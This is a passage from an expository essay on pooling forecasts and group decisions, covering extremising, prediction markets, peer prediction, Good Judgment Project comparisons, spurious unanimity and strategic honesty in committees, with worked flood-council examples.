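Nobody knows $\rho$ in practice, so forecasters estimate $a$ from earlier questions. The Good Judgment Project did this in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. It ran prediction polls, which ask people for probabilities, score them and pool them by formula. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project set $a$ at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of elite forecasters, which would turn an average of 70% into 78% and 75%. The elite teams may have needed less correction because they shared more information, or because their members were less timid to begin with.

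The council has no such history of floods to learn from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) acknowledges that the amount and direction of the correction depend on past questions with known answers. The direction is a problem because the formula pushes the forecast away from 50% when it should push it away from the prior. In the town where everyone starts at 90%, the formula would raise a forecast of 70%, although the correct probability is lower. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also recommends taking the prior into account, and finds cases in which a group should make its average less extreme.

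Track records can help here too, for a slightly different reason than with votes. A vote doesn't show how good the voter's evidence is, so a more accurate voter needs a larger weight. A well-calibrated forecaster with strong evidence already reports a more extreme probability, which has more influence on the pooled forecast. Extra weights are useful when people misjudge their own evidence. Suppose one member says 84% whenever the evidence justifies 70%. The reported odds are about $(7/3)^2$ instead of $7/3$, so the member doubles the log-odds, and a weight of one half corrects this.

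The Good Judgment Project's weights were much more unequal, and also depended on how often people updated their forecasts and how they scored on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. The accuracy settings gave the best forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one in ordinary teams, and about 13 times in elite teams. The project also dropped older forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20% in ordinary teams. All this requires many scored questions, or the council will give extra weight to forecasters who were just lucky.

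### What written reasons add

Even a perfectly chosen weight can't recover information missing from the forecasts. Suppose two members are estimating the chance of a flood. Both have read the same alarming newspaper story, and each also has a private clue that points the other way. The story and the two private clues are each right 70% of the time, so each member's evidence cancels out and both report 50%. But between them they have one alarming clue and two reassuring ones, which makes the chance of a flood 30%. If the story had been reassuring and the private clues alarming, both would still have reported 50%, but the chance of a flood would have been 70%.

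A group can learn more from its members' forecasts if each member adds a sentence of explanation. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, these reasons let each expert distinguish new evidence from evidence that an earlier expert has already counted. The reasons don't help if the experts' evidence overlaps completely or not at all.

However, experts have little incentive to write reasons. If the council pays them for improving its forecast and believes their numbers, they can earn the full payment with a number alone. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that experts report in turn to a supervisor who commits to ignoring any number that comes without a reason. Each expert's pay depends on how much the supervisor's logarithmic score improves after their report. If the pay covers the effort of writing, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give honest numbers and honest reasons. Still, an expert could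 give false reasons that support the same number. Paying experts partly for the supervisor's later accuracy would help, since false reasons mislead whoever reports next. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a good argument for the Delphi practice of circulating reasons along with estimates.

A single forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) studies AI forecasters that start from a base probability and multiply the odds up or down for each relevant factor. Several factors may share a cause, as when a wet autumn, high groundwater and a full reservoir all reflect the same rain. A check for independence merged correlated factors in 43% of the questions. Without it, the forecasts on those questions were more overconfident and had worse Brier scores.

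### Prediction markets

Suppose a contract in a prediction market pays £1 if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't. A member who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain by buying below 60p and by selling above it, so the price gives some indication of what traders believe.

Most large prediction markets, including Polymarket and Kalshi, use an order book. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and they trade when a buyer's price meets a seller's. This works well with many traders, but in a council of nine, a member who has just spoken to the engineer may find nobody to trade with, and anyone who leaves an offer open risks losing money to a colleague with newer information.

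The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule replaces the missing trader with a formula that always quotes a price. Let $q_Y$ and $q_N$ be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold. The cost function is

$$C(q_Y,q_N)=b\ln\left(e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}\right),$$

and anyone who changes the totals pays the change in $C$. The current price of a "yes" contract is the slope of $C$:

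$$P_Y=\frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}}.$$

Suppose nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50p, and $b$ is 250, the value that the Good Judgment Project used. A member buys 100 "yes" contracts. The price rises to $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+1)$, or 59.87p, and the member pays

$$250\ln\left(e^{0.4}+1\right)-250\ln 2=£54.97.$$

If the flood comes, the contracts pay £100 and the member gains £45.03. If it doesn't, the member loses £54.97. (Atanasov and colleagues use the same trade as an example and give a very slightly higher average price.)

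The gain of £45.03 equals $250(\ln 0.5987-\ln 0.5)$. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader's profit is always $b$ times the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one, so the market applies a logarithmic scoring rule to each member in turn. A member who trades only once and cares only about expected profit therefore does best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

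The parameter $b$ determines how far a trade moves the price. With $b=25$, the same 100 contracts would take it from 50p to 98p, so a small $b$ makes the price cheaper to distort. A large $b$ increases the council's possible loss, which is in effect what it pays for its members' information. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 50p, the most it can lose is $b\ln 2$, which is £173 when $b$ is 250. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) derives the same bound.

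Markets also have the problem of overlapping evidence. A member who sees the price at 70p and has an alarming clue should move it to 84p if the clue is new, but leave it alone if the last trader had the same clue. The member can't tell from the price which is the case. Members who can trade more than once may also gain by holding back what they know, or by bluffing first.

### Why the price isn't always the average belief

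Even when everyone trades on what they believe, the price may differ from the average belief. Suppose six council members put the chance of a flood at 70% and three put it at 10%, so the average is 50%. Each has £1 and spends all of it on whichever contract looks underpriced. At a price of 67p, the six spend £6 on nine "yes" contracts, and the three spend £3 on nine "no" contracts at 33p each. The market clears at 67p, well above the average belief.

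The economist Charles Manski raised this objection, and Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that the two figures are close under plausible assumptions. If the members bet more cautiously, maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price in this example is exactly 50p. When traders' wealth differs, the price is an average of their probability estimates that gives richer traders more weight.

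Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, compared prices with results in 275 Polymarket markets on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. At mid-range prices, the less likely side was overpriced by about 4p in the pound on average, and the favourite underpriced by about the same amount. These markets are much faster than one about a flood, so the error in a flood market may be a different size.

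Order books can also give inconsistent prices when a question has several possible answers. Someone who buys "yes" on every answer is certain to collect £1, so the prices should add up to £1. Hanson's formula guarantees this. Zang and colleagues studied 16,036 Polymarket events with a separate order book for each answer and found that buying "yes" on every answer cost more when there were more answers. Nearly all of the increase came from the gap between the buying price and the midpoint of the buying and selling prices.

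### When nobody will learn the answer

Forecasts can be scored, and market bets settled, only once the outcome is known. But if the council builds the wall, it may never find out whether the old river bank would have held. In that case, it can only compare its members' reports with one another.

Paying members for agreeing with each other would punish anyone with unusual evidence. Suppose the prior probability of a severe flood is 10%, and each member has a clue that is right 70% of the time. A member whose clue points to a flood still thinks there is only a 38% chance that a given colleague's clue does too, so the member is more likely to match the colleague by reporting "no flood".

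Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for this. The organiser turns each member's report into a forecast of what a colleague will report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Here the forecast probability that the colleague will say "flood" is 38% if the member reports "flood" and 32% if the member reports "no flood". If the colleague is honest, the member gets the best expected score by being honest too.

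The method has three weaknesses. The organiser must know the prior and the quality of the clues. Lying adds little to a member's penalty, in this case only 0.004 on the Brier scale. Worst of all, members can lower their penalties by colluding. If they all say "no flood" whatever they have seen, each gets a penalty of 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 if they are all honest.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need to know the prior. Each member gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Members earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In a large enough group, answering honestly is an equilibrium, because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it is more common than others expect.

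In 2017 Prelec and colleagues used the same two questions to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most. Suppose the council asks the whole town whether the old bank is sound. If it is sound, 90% of residents have noticed nothing wrong and 10% have seen a harmless damp patch. If it is unsound, 60% have noticed nothing and 40% have seen damp. Everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the bank is sound. Those who have noticed nothing then think it probably is sound, and those who have seen damp think it probably isn't.

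| If the bank is really unsound | Share of residents | Their answer | Share they expect to say "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed nothing | 60% | sound | 78% |
| Saw damp | 40% | unsound | 66% |
| Whole town | 100% | 60% say "sound" | 73% on average |

The 60% majority who say the bank is sound are wrong. But on average people predicted that 73% would say so, which makes "unsound" the surprisingly popular answer, and the method correctly picks it. If the bank were sound, 90% would say so, against an average prediction of 77%, and the method would again be right. The method works fairly well even for a council of nine with the same kind of evidence, picking the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority vote.

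Asking forecasters to predict each other's forecasts can also show which of two forecasters knows more. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) gives an example in which one forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain and expects the other to say 30%. The other says 30% and expects the first to say the same. If one of them has all the other's information and something extra, it must be the first, who correctly predicted the other's forecast.

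These results depend on strong assumptions about what people know. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) study two experts whose evidence may be correlated in any way. In the worst case, no rule that uses the experts' predictions about each other does better than always following the first expert. Such predictions help in some cases when the experts' evidence is independent given the truth. Kong also describes a case in which the predictions can never help. Two people each see the result of a separate coin toss, and the event happens if the results differ. The two results together determine the answer, but each person reports 50% and expects the other to report 50%, and so on through every further level of expectation. To learn the answer, they would have to tell each other what they saw.

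False beliefs can be surprisingly popular too. If 20% of a town believes a false rumour that the bank is unsound, and most people think that hardly anyone believes it, the method will give "unsound" as the answer.

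## Which method has forecast best?

Which of these methods is most accurate depends on how much information people share in a discussion and how carefully they trade, so researchers can't determine it from theory alone. Instead, they have compared the methods directly, at first with small groups of students and later with thousands of volunteers. No method has been the most accurate in every comparison. In the largest tests, a carefully weighted poll did at least as well as a prediction market, and the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice between poll and market.

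### Talking and trading in the laboratory

In *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems* (2007), Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran asked 24 groups of four students to predict how five unreleased mobile phones would divide the student market. Half the groups talked until they agreed on a set of figures. In the other half, members took turns trading shares in the phones with an automated market maker. Shares in each phone started at $20, each purchase or sale moved their price by $1, and a share in a phone with 20% of the market would pay $20.

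When estimates were averaged over twelve groups, both methods ranked all five phones correctly. But a firm usually holds only one meeting, and single groups were much less reliable, especially the discussion groups. Estimates for the same phone had a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points across discussion groups and 3.2 across trading groups. The trading groups' average error was 2.9 points, about half that of the discussion groups.

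Some of that advantage may come from the $20 starting price. The phones weren't on sale yet, so the researchers used a survey of 134 people as the true answer. The shares in the survey ran from 13% to 29%. Someone who predicted 20% for every phone would have had an average error of 4.9 points, probably about as good as the talking groups, so a market whose prices barely moved from $20 would have looked fairly accurate and very consistent. The prizes may also have mattered. A reader of *Talking Versus Trading*, a blog post about the experiment, pointed out that each talking group had to beat eleven others, while each trader had to beat only three, which gave the talking groups more reason to gamble on an unusual answer. The traders could also talk to each other, so the experiment compared talking alone with talking plus trading.

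In the groups that talked, leaving out one extreme case, a group's error closely followed the private error of the member the others named as most influential. It bore almost no relation to the average error of all the members. The groups seem to have corrected ordinary members' mistakes but not those of their most influential member. The starting price can't explain that failure.

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested the four methods on 227 students in 44 groups, eleven for each method. Each group answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure for 1900 was 4.1%. The face-to-face groups met and agreed on answers. In the nominal groups, members wrote estimates alone, discussed them, and then wrote final estimates alone. The median of the final estimates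 was the group's answer. The Delphi groups exchanged anonymous estimates and comments by computer over two rounds, and the market groups traded with an automated market maker.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that did significantly better than averaging the members' first estimates. Markets did worse than ordinary meetings on three of the ten questions and better on none. Participants found markets the hardest method to use and the least satisfying.

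These traders sat behind partitions and couldn't explain their trades, which may be why they did worse than the traders who predicted phone sales. The students also had much the same general knowledge, so had little private information to trade on. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help more when members know different things, or when junior members are reluctant to contradict senior ones. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment in which markets and Delphi also did equally well on harder, long-term forecasting problems. On this evidence, a council of nine has little reason to set up a market if it can run a Delphi exercise.

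### The Good Judgment Project

The largest comparisons come from the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the project, which won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, answered questions such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon before a given date. The project randomly assigned most of them to trade in a prediction market, answer a poll alone, or answer a poll in a team whose members could share information. Random assignment matters because people who choose to trade may already be better forecasters.

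In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues analysed early results from more than 2,000 forecasters and found that teams and markets both beat the average of people forecasting alone. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reported a later, longer test in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts, but the team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions.

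The market in that test used an order book. During one of the two seasons, the project also ran a market with Hanson's formula and randomly assigned about 1,300 people between the two markets. Atanasov and colleagues report that over 147 questions, the order book had a Brier score of 0.245 and Hanson's market 0.211. (Lower is better, and on the project's doubled scale, always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.) The order book tended to do worst on questions with few traders, as Hanson had predicted, though the correlation was weak. The polls' earlier advantage was therefore partly due to the market's use of an order book.

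In the final season, the project compared team polls with Hanson's kind of market. It tested each method with one crowd of more than 400 ordinary forecasters and one of "superforecasters", the project's name for people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The polls had 139 superforecasters and the market had 122. All four crowds forecast the same 136 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score, larger crowd | Brier score, elite crowd |
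|---|---|---|
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |

With the full formula, polls scored slightly better than markets in both crowds, but the difference could be due to chance ($p=0.13$). Elite crowds scored about 21% better than larger ones, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most veteran superforecasters chose whether to join the poll or the market, and most chose the poll, which may have slightly improved its score. The elite market's prices were also not extreme enough. Extremising them by the same amount as the elite polls would have improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156.

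These gains are useful but modest. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores 0.215 by assigning a 67% probability to the right answer and 0.156 by assigning it 72%.

Atanasov and colleagues also cite a finding that the elite polls were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. However, the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence services, so the difference in accuracy may come partly from how each side combined its forecasts, as well as from who made them.

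### Asking traders what they believe

If a market worked perfectly, its price would already reflect everything its traders were willing to say. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested this with 113 yes-or-no questions in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* They studied 535 people whom the project had assigned to an order-book market. Before placing an order, these traders had to state how likely they thought the event was.

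| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the extremised beliefs | 0.210 |

The extremised beliefs and the combined forecast have the same score, but only the combined forecast was significantly better than the price ($p=0.004$, compared with 0.15 for beliefs alone). The price makes up half of the combined forecast, so the forecast's lead over the price varies less between questions and is easier to distinguish from luck. Since adding traders' stated beliefs to the price improved the forecast, those beliefs contained information that their trades had not put into the price.

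This doesn't show that a poll could have replaced the market, because traders could see the latest price when they stated their beliefs, so their answers partly reflected it. Order books were also the weaker kind of market, and a better kind might have captured more information.

Beliefs helped most when the answer was still months away. In the first half of a question's life, beliefs scored 0.232 and prices 0.271, where lower is better. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 to 0.191. Dana and colleagues found that beliefs attached to unmatched orders added nothing to the accuracy of the rest, which suggests that the early gap did not arise because informed traders placed orders that nobody accepted, keeping their knowledge out of the price.

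### People, teams, training and formulas

In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's success to training, teams and markets, putting the best forecasters together, and better formulas for pooling forecasts. The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much some of these contributed.

Dana and colleagues' results isolate the effect of the formula, because every version used the same people and the same statements. The formula improved the score by 0.073. Dropping old forecasts accounted for 0.034 of this, weighting by past accuracy for 0.032, and extremising for only 0.007, although the shares might have been different if the researchers had added the steps in another order. Dropping old forecasts is also the easiest step, and a council can get the same benefit by asking every member for a fresh forecast just before it decides.

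In the project's final season, choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than using the full formula did. With simple averaging, the elite polls scored 0.062 better than the larger, ordinary polls, while the formula improved the ordinary polls' score by 0.025. Two elite teams, with 24 to 28 members between them, averaged about 0.176 without any formula, much better than the 430 people in the ordinary polls did with a formula. Teamwork can't fully explain the elite forecasters' advantage, because elite traders worked alone and still beat ordinary traders.

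Talent may not fully explain the elite forecasters' success. All of them had at least one season of practice, whereas 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that year. The project also invited the elite forecasters to workshops, and they were unusually diligent, answering more than 70% of the questions and making over five forecasts on each. A manager who picks last year's best forecasters gets all these advantages at once, but the experiment can't show how much each one contributes.

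Finding such people takes a lot of scored questions. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between one season's rank and the next was about 0.4 in polls and 0.2 in markets, where a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's rank. But the top 2% of traders did have skill. When the project moved them into the elite polls, they forecast as well as newcomers who had qualified through polls. A council of nine is too small to select an elite this way, but over a few years it could learn which members' forecasts to give more weight on questions that come up often.

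Teamwork and training had smaller but fairly well-established benefits. Teams beat people working alone in the early results. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training in probability improved individual forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Training doesn't explain the differences between the final season's four crowds, because all the participants had completed it.

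### Longer horizons

Half of the project's questions closed within 82 days. Its organisers chose questions that would have clear answers soon, because they couldn't score the others. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to rare events or long-term trends. That warning covers forecasts of a severe flood during a wall's lifetime, because such a flood is rare and the forecast spans many years.

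In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast longer-term risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI, with prizes for persuading other participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

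Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest instead that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when they don't risk embarrassment soon. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

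The format may also be to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant described waiting more than a week for feedback, and another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics. Discussion worked much better in the experiments where people could check each other's reasoning, which is hard to do for a claim about extinction by 2100.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. This doesn't contradict the Good Judgment Project's results, because its superforecasters had mostly proved themselves against other volunteers rather than specialists.

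Both groups also underestimated progress in AI and were too hopeful about clean technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it reached that level, and experts gave it 8.6%. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

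Pooling still helped, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits simple rules. A council that forecasts floods should at least check whether its members' forecasts are more accurate than extending the trend in past river records.

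Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, so it doesn't clearly indicate whether 6% or 1% is closer to the true risk of extinction. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the same people remain accurate over eight years.

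## What if members differ in both interests and information?

When members want different things and know different things, each problem makes the other worse. A vote can hide disagreement about the evidence, and members who want different results have reason to mislead each other about what they know.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose two council members, Ann and Bob, own farms on opposite banks of the river. The council is considering a relief channel that will protect one bank and send more water towards the other, but nobody is sure which. Let $x$ be the claim that it will protect Ann's bank. Ann gains 10 points from the channel if $x$ is true and loses 15 if it isn't, and she thinks $x$ is 80% likely. Bob has the opposite stakes and thinks $x$ is only 20% likely. Each of them therefore expects to gain

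$$0.8\times 10-0.2\times 15=5,$$

and both vote for the channel. If they first averaged their probabilities, they would both put $x$ at 50%, expect to lose 2.5 points, and vote against it.

Whatever the river does, one of them will gain 10 from the channel and the other will lose 15, so together they lose 5. They would not both want it if they agreed on the probability of $x$, because Ann needs $x$ to be more than 60% likely and Bob needs it to be less than 40% likely. But majority rule, the pivotal tax and quadratic voting would all approve the channel, because each method starts from what members expect to gain, and Ann and Bob both expect to gain 5. Nobody can tell from the votes that their beliefs are incompatible.

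The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects to the principle that a group should always prefer what all its members prefer. He argues that agreement should bind the group when members agree for the same reasons, but not when they agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs.

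The same conflict arises beyond this example. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied procedures that form the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone, form its values from their values alone, and then maximise expected value. They also required the group to adopt any probability that all its members shared, and never to choose an option when everyone preferred another. They proved that the group must then take its probabilities from a single member. In Ann and Bob's case, if the group counts their gains and losses equally, the channel loses 5 points in total whatever probability the group adopts, so no way of pooling probabilities could justify it. To approve the channel using Ann's 80%, the group would have to give her gains and losses more than twice the weight of Bob's.

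Defenders of the unanimity principle can reply that nobody has the standing to overrule Ann and Bob. When two adults bet on a horse race, each expects to win, and few people would stop them merely because they can't both be right. This reply is strong if Ann and Bob are risking only their own farms. It is much weaker when they are spending the town's money, because they are then responsible for the result to people who never accepted the bet. Defenders can also say that 50% is just one more opinion about the river, but that has little force here because Ann and Bob together lose 5 points whatever the probability.

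Ann and Bob could also compare evidence before they vote, a remedy that overrules nobody. Bob gains only if Ann is wrong, so his enthusiasm for the channel should worry her. If they both started at 50% and each has one independent clue that is right 80% of the time, their opposing clues cancel out, and the correct probability is 50%.

If a group does want a formula, it has to weaken the unanimity principle. One weaker version makes unanimous preferences binding only when members agree on the relevant probabilities, which lets the group average both values and beliefs. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) also requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Given a minimal unanimity condition and continuity, the group must combine values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric average, as in the logarithmic pool. For Ann and Bob, the geometric average of their beliefs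 is again 50%, and with equal weights the group rejects the channel.

### Smith and the snow

Ann and Bob were honest about what they knew. Meirowitz (2005), in *Deliberative democracy or market democracy*, studies what happens when members can gain by lying.

In the example, the residents of a townhouse community must decide whether to keep the firm that clears snow from their driveways or hire a rival. Both firms charge the same price per visit, but nobody knows how often the rival would come. Some residents want frequent visits, while others would accept more snow to save money. Mr Smith is in the second group and suspects that most of his neighbours are in the first. His friend Mr Jones, whose community uses the rival, persuades him that it makes fewer visits than the present firm, so Smith wants to hire it. To win his neighbours' support, he falsely tells the meeting that, according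 to Jones, the service is excellent and the firm comes three times a day in big storms.

In the formal model, the two types of member want opposite things once they know the facts, and each member has an independent clue. The goal is to make the choice that a majority would make if all the clues were public. A member's report matters only when the other clues are so evenly balanced that one more would tip the decision, so the member should consider who would use the information in that case.

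Suppose there are nine residents, and Smith thinks that each of the other eight has a 60% chance of wanting frequent visits. There is then a 59% chance that at least five of them do, and only a 17% chance that at least five share his own taste. Otherwise they split four to four. If Smith is honest about both his taste and his clue, the group makes the choice that his clue favours for him in 41% of the cases in which his report matters. If he lies about both, that rises to 83%. (When the others split evenly, his claimed taste decides which side is the majority, so the two lies cancel and he gets the same result as if he had been honest.)

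Meirowitz proves that with independent clues and no payments, a procedure can always reach the informed majority's choice only if members of both types think they are at least as likely to be in the majority as in the minority. The revelation principle extends this result to every possible procedure, including several rounds of debate, secret reports and a neutral moderator. If everyone already knows who wants what, a single dissenter makes it impossible to always reach that choice. But both types can expect to be in the majority if tastes are correlated, so that each resident's own taste is a good guide to the neighbours'. Residents who wrongly expect to be in the majority will still be honest.

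The other solution is for at least three members to observe each fact. If Smith and two of his neighbours have all spoken to Jones, the group can believe whichever report at least two of them give, and Smith can't change the result by lying. With only two witnesses, conflicting reports would show that somebody had lied but not who. Two would be enough if the group could respond to conflicting reports by choosing something everyone dislikes, such as no snow removal.

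This reverses some of the advice for groups with a common interest. A jury whose members all read the same report loses accuracy, because the extra readers add no evidence. In a divided group, the extra readers discourage the first one from misrepresenting the report. Meirowitz notes that a new member who knows what somebody else already knows may be more useful than one with new information. The council could therefore send three members with different interests to hear the engineer, instead of relying on whoever knows him.

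The model assumes the sharpest possible conflict, with the two types disagreeing in every state, and requires the group to make the right choice every time. A moderator could do fairly well by promising to side with the price-sensitive residents some of the time even when they are outnumbered, which gives Smith a reason to tell the truth. With the figures above, the moderator would do this about 35% of the time under Meirowitz's formula, so the majority would get honest information but often not get its way.

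### Paying for accuracy

A group can also pay members directly for honesty. Suppose the residents write down their clues before voting, and the treasurer later pays a fixed sum to everyone whose written clue turned out to be right. To find how large the payment must be, assume the rival is equally likely to make more or fewer visits than the present firm, each clue is right 70% of the time, and Smith values getting his preferred firm at £100.

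Smith's clue is decisive 13.6% of the time, and in those cases lying raises his chance of a favourable choice by 42 percentage points. If his clue is right, a lie therefore gains him £5.72 on average but costs him the payment. If his clue is wrong, a lie loses him £5.72 on average but earns him the payment. Since the clue is more likely to be right than wrong, honesty is better whenever the payment is above £5.72. An honest member collects the payment 70% of the time, so a contribution of about £4 from each resident covers the payments on average.

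These payments amount to a small compulsory bet. Meirowitz shows that members can place this bet by choosing between two securities, one for each state, and then see how many people chose each before they vote. A suitably designed market in which trading sets the price also works. In large groups the payments can be tiny, because one clue hardly ever changes the decision. With 99 residents, the same calculation gives payments of less than a fifth of a penny each.

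However, £5.72 is enough only for someone with £100 at stake. A farmer who stands to lose £100,000 would need £5,724, and the council would have to know the size of that potential loss in advance. People with unusually large stakes have the most reason to lie and may also have the best information.

If the council never learns the truth, it can't pay for accuracy. Meirowitz's alternative is to pay members when enough others give the same report. For example, there could be two clubs, with a prize for the larger one. In the snow example, £7.65 is enough if the payment depends on at least five colleagues agreeing. But as with other payments for agreement, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same report whatever they have seen.

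### Talking before the vote

Few members would disagree whatever the facts were, as Smith and his neighbours do. More often they would agree if they knew the facts, but they differ about which mistake is worse. Suppose a flood committee has three members, each with a clue that is right 70% of the time. Two are cautious and want the wall if the chance of a flood is at least one in six. The third is thrifty and wants it only if the chance is at least five in six.

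| Clues pointing to a flood | Chance of a flood | Cautious members | Thrifty member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | no wall | no wall |
| 1 | 30% | wall | no wall |
| 2 | 70% | wall | no wall |
| 3 | 93% | wall | wall |

The members state their clues at the same time and then decide by majority vote. If everybody is honest, the committee builds the wall unless all three clues are reassuring. The thrifty member's statement then matters only when both colleagues have reassuring clues. In that case the chance of a flood is at most 30%, so the thrifty member doesn't want the wall and will claim to have a reassuring clue whether or not that is true. The others can work this out and should ignore the claim. The same argument would apply to an outside adviser, human or AI, with known aims of its own.

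Coughlan proved this result in the paper that defended unanimous juries. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2017) calls it a "negative result" for groups whose members know each other's preferences. If members would still disagree after sharing all the evidence, honest talk followed by sincere voting is not an equilibrium. Small differences in preferences do no harm, however. If the thrifty member wanted the wall at any chance of a flood above 25%, one flood clue would be enough for all three, and nobody would have a reason to lie.

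David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen studied committees whose members don't know each other's preferences. According to *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that when three members make simultaneous public statements before voting, they share more information and make fewer mistakes under majority rule than under unanimity. They also showed that, in committees of any size, members who can fully share their information in equilibrium under unanimity can also do so under any other rule.

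Gerardi and Yariv place no limit on how members talk, so there may be many rounds, private conversations or a mediator. They prove that all voting rules except the two kinds of unanimity then allow exactly the same equilibrium results. In their proof, the members settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. Unless the rule requires unanimity, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so nobody has a reason to try. What each member is willing to reveal depends on how the group will use the information, not on whether the rule requires five votes or seven. Under unanimity, one member can break the agreement when voting, so the group can achieve fewer results.

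Gerardi and Yariv show that the result holds even if members never vote for something they dislike just because their vote makes no difference, provided that no member is a partisan who wants one option whatever the evidence. They also extend it to more than two options and to rules such as plurality and the Borda count. But they compare only the equilibria that are possible under each rule, so a group that needs seven votes might still talk differently from one that needs five and settle into a different equilibrium.

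### What groups did when they could talk

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), which found that discussion reduced the differences between voting rules, also tested groups whose members could have different preferences. The experiment compared voting in private with voting after free conversation. Each participant had a private clue about which option was correct, and knew their own preferences but not other people's.

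Le Quement and Marcin found that the dominant pattern was for people to announce their clues truthfully and then vote with the majority of the announced clues. If everybody does this, the vote is unanimous, so the number of votes the rule requires makes no difference. Gerardi and Yariv's theorem shows only that groups can reach the same results under different rules, and this shared habit helps to explain why real groups might do so. Goeree and Yariv also reported that the groups' choices were consistent with maximising the members' total welfare, given all the information they held collectively.

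### Why people told the truth, and who didn't

Participants may have been so honest for several reasons. Because they didn't know each other's preferences, many may have expected to be in the majority, which in Meirowitz's model is a good reason to be honest. Free conversation may have made them friendlier and more concerned about the group's total earnings. Or they may not have noticed that lying could earn them more.

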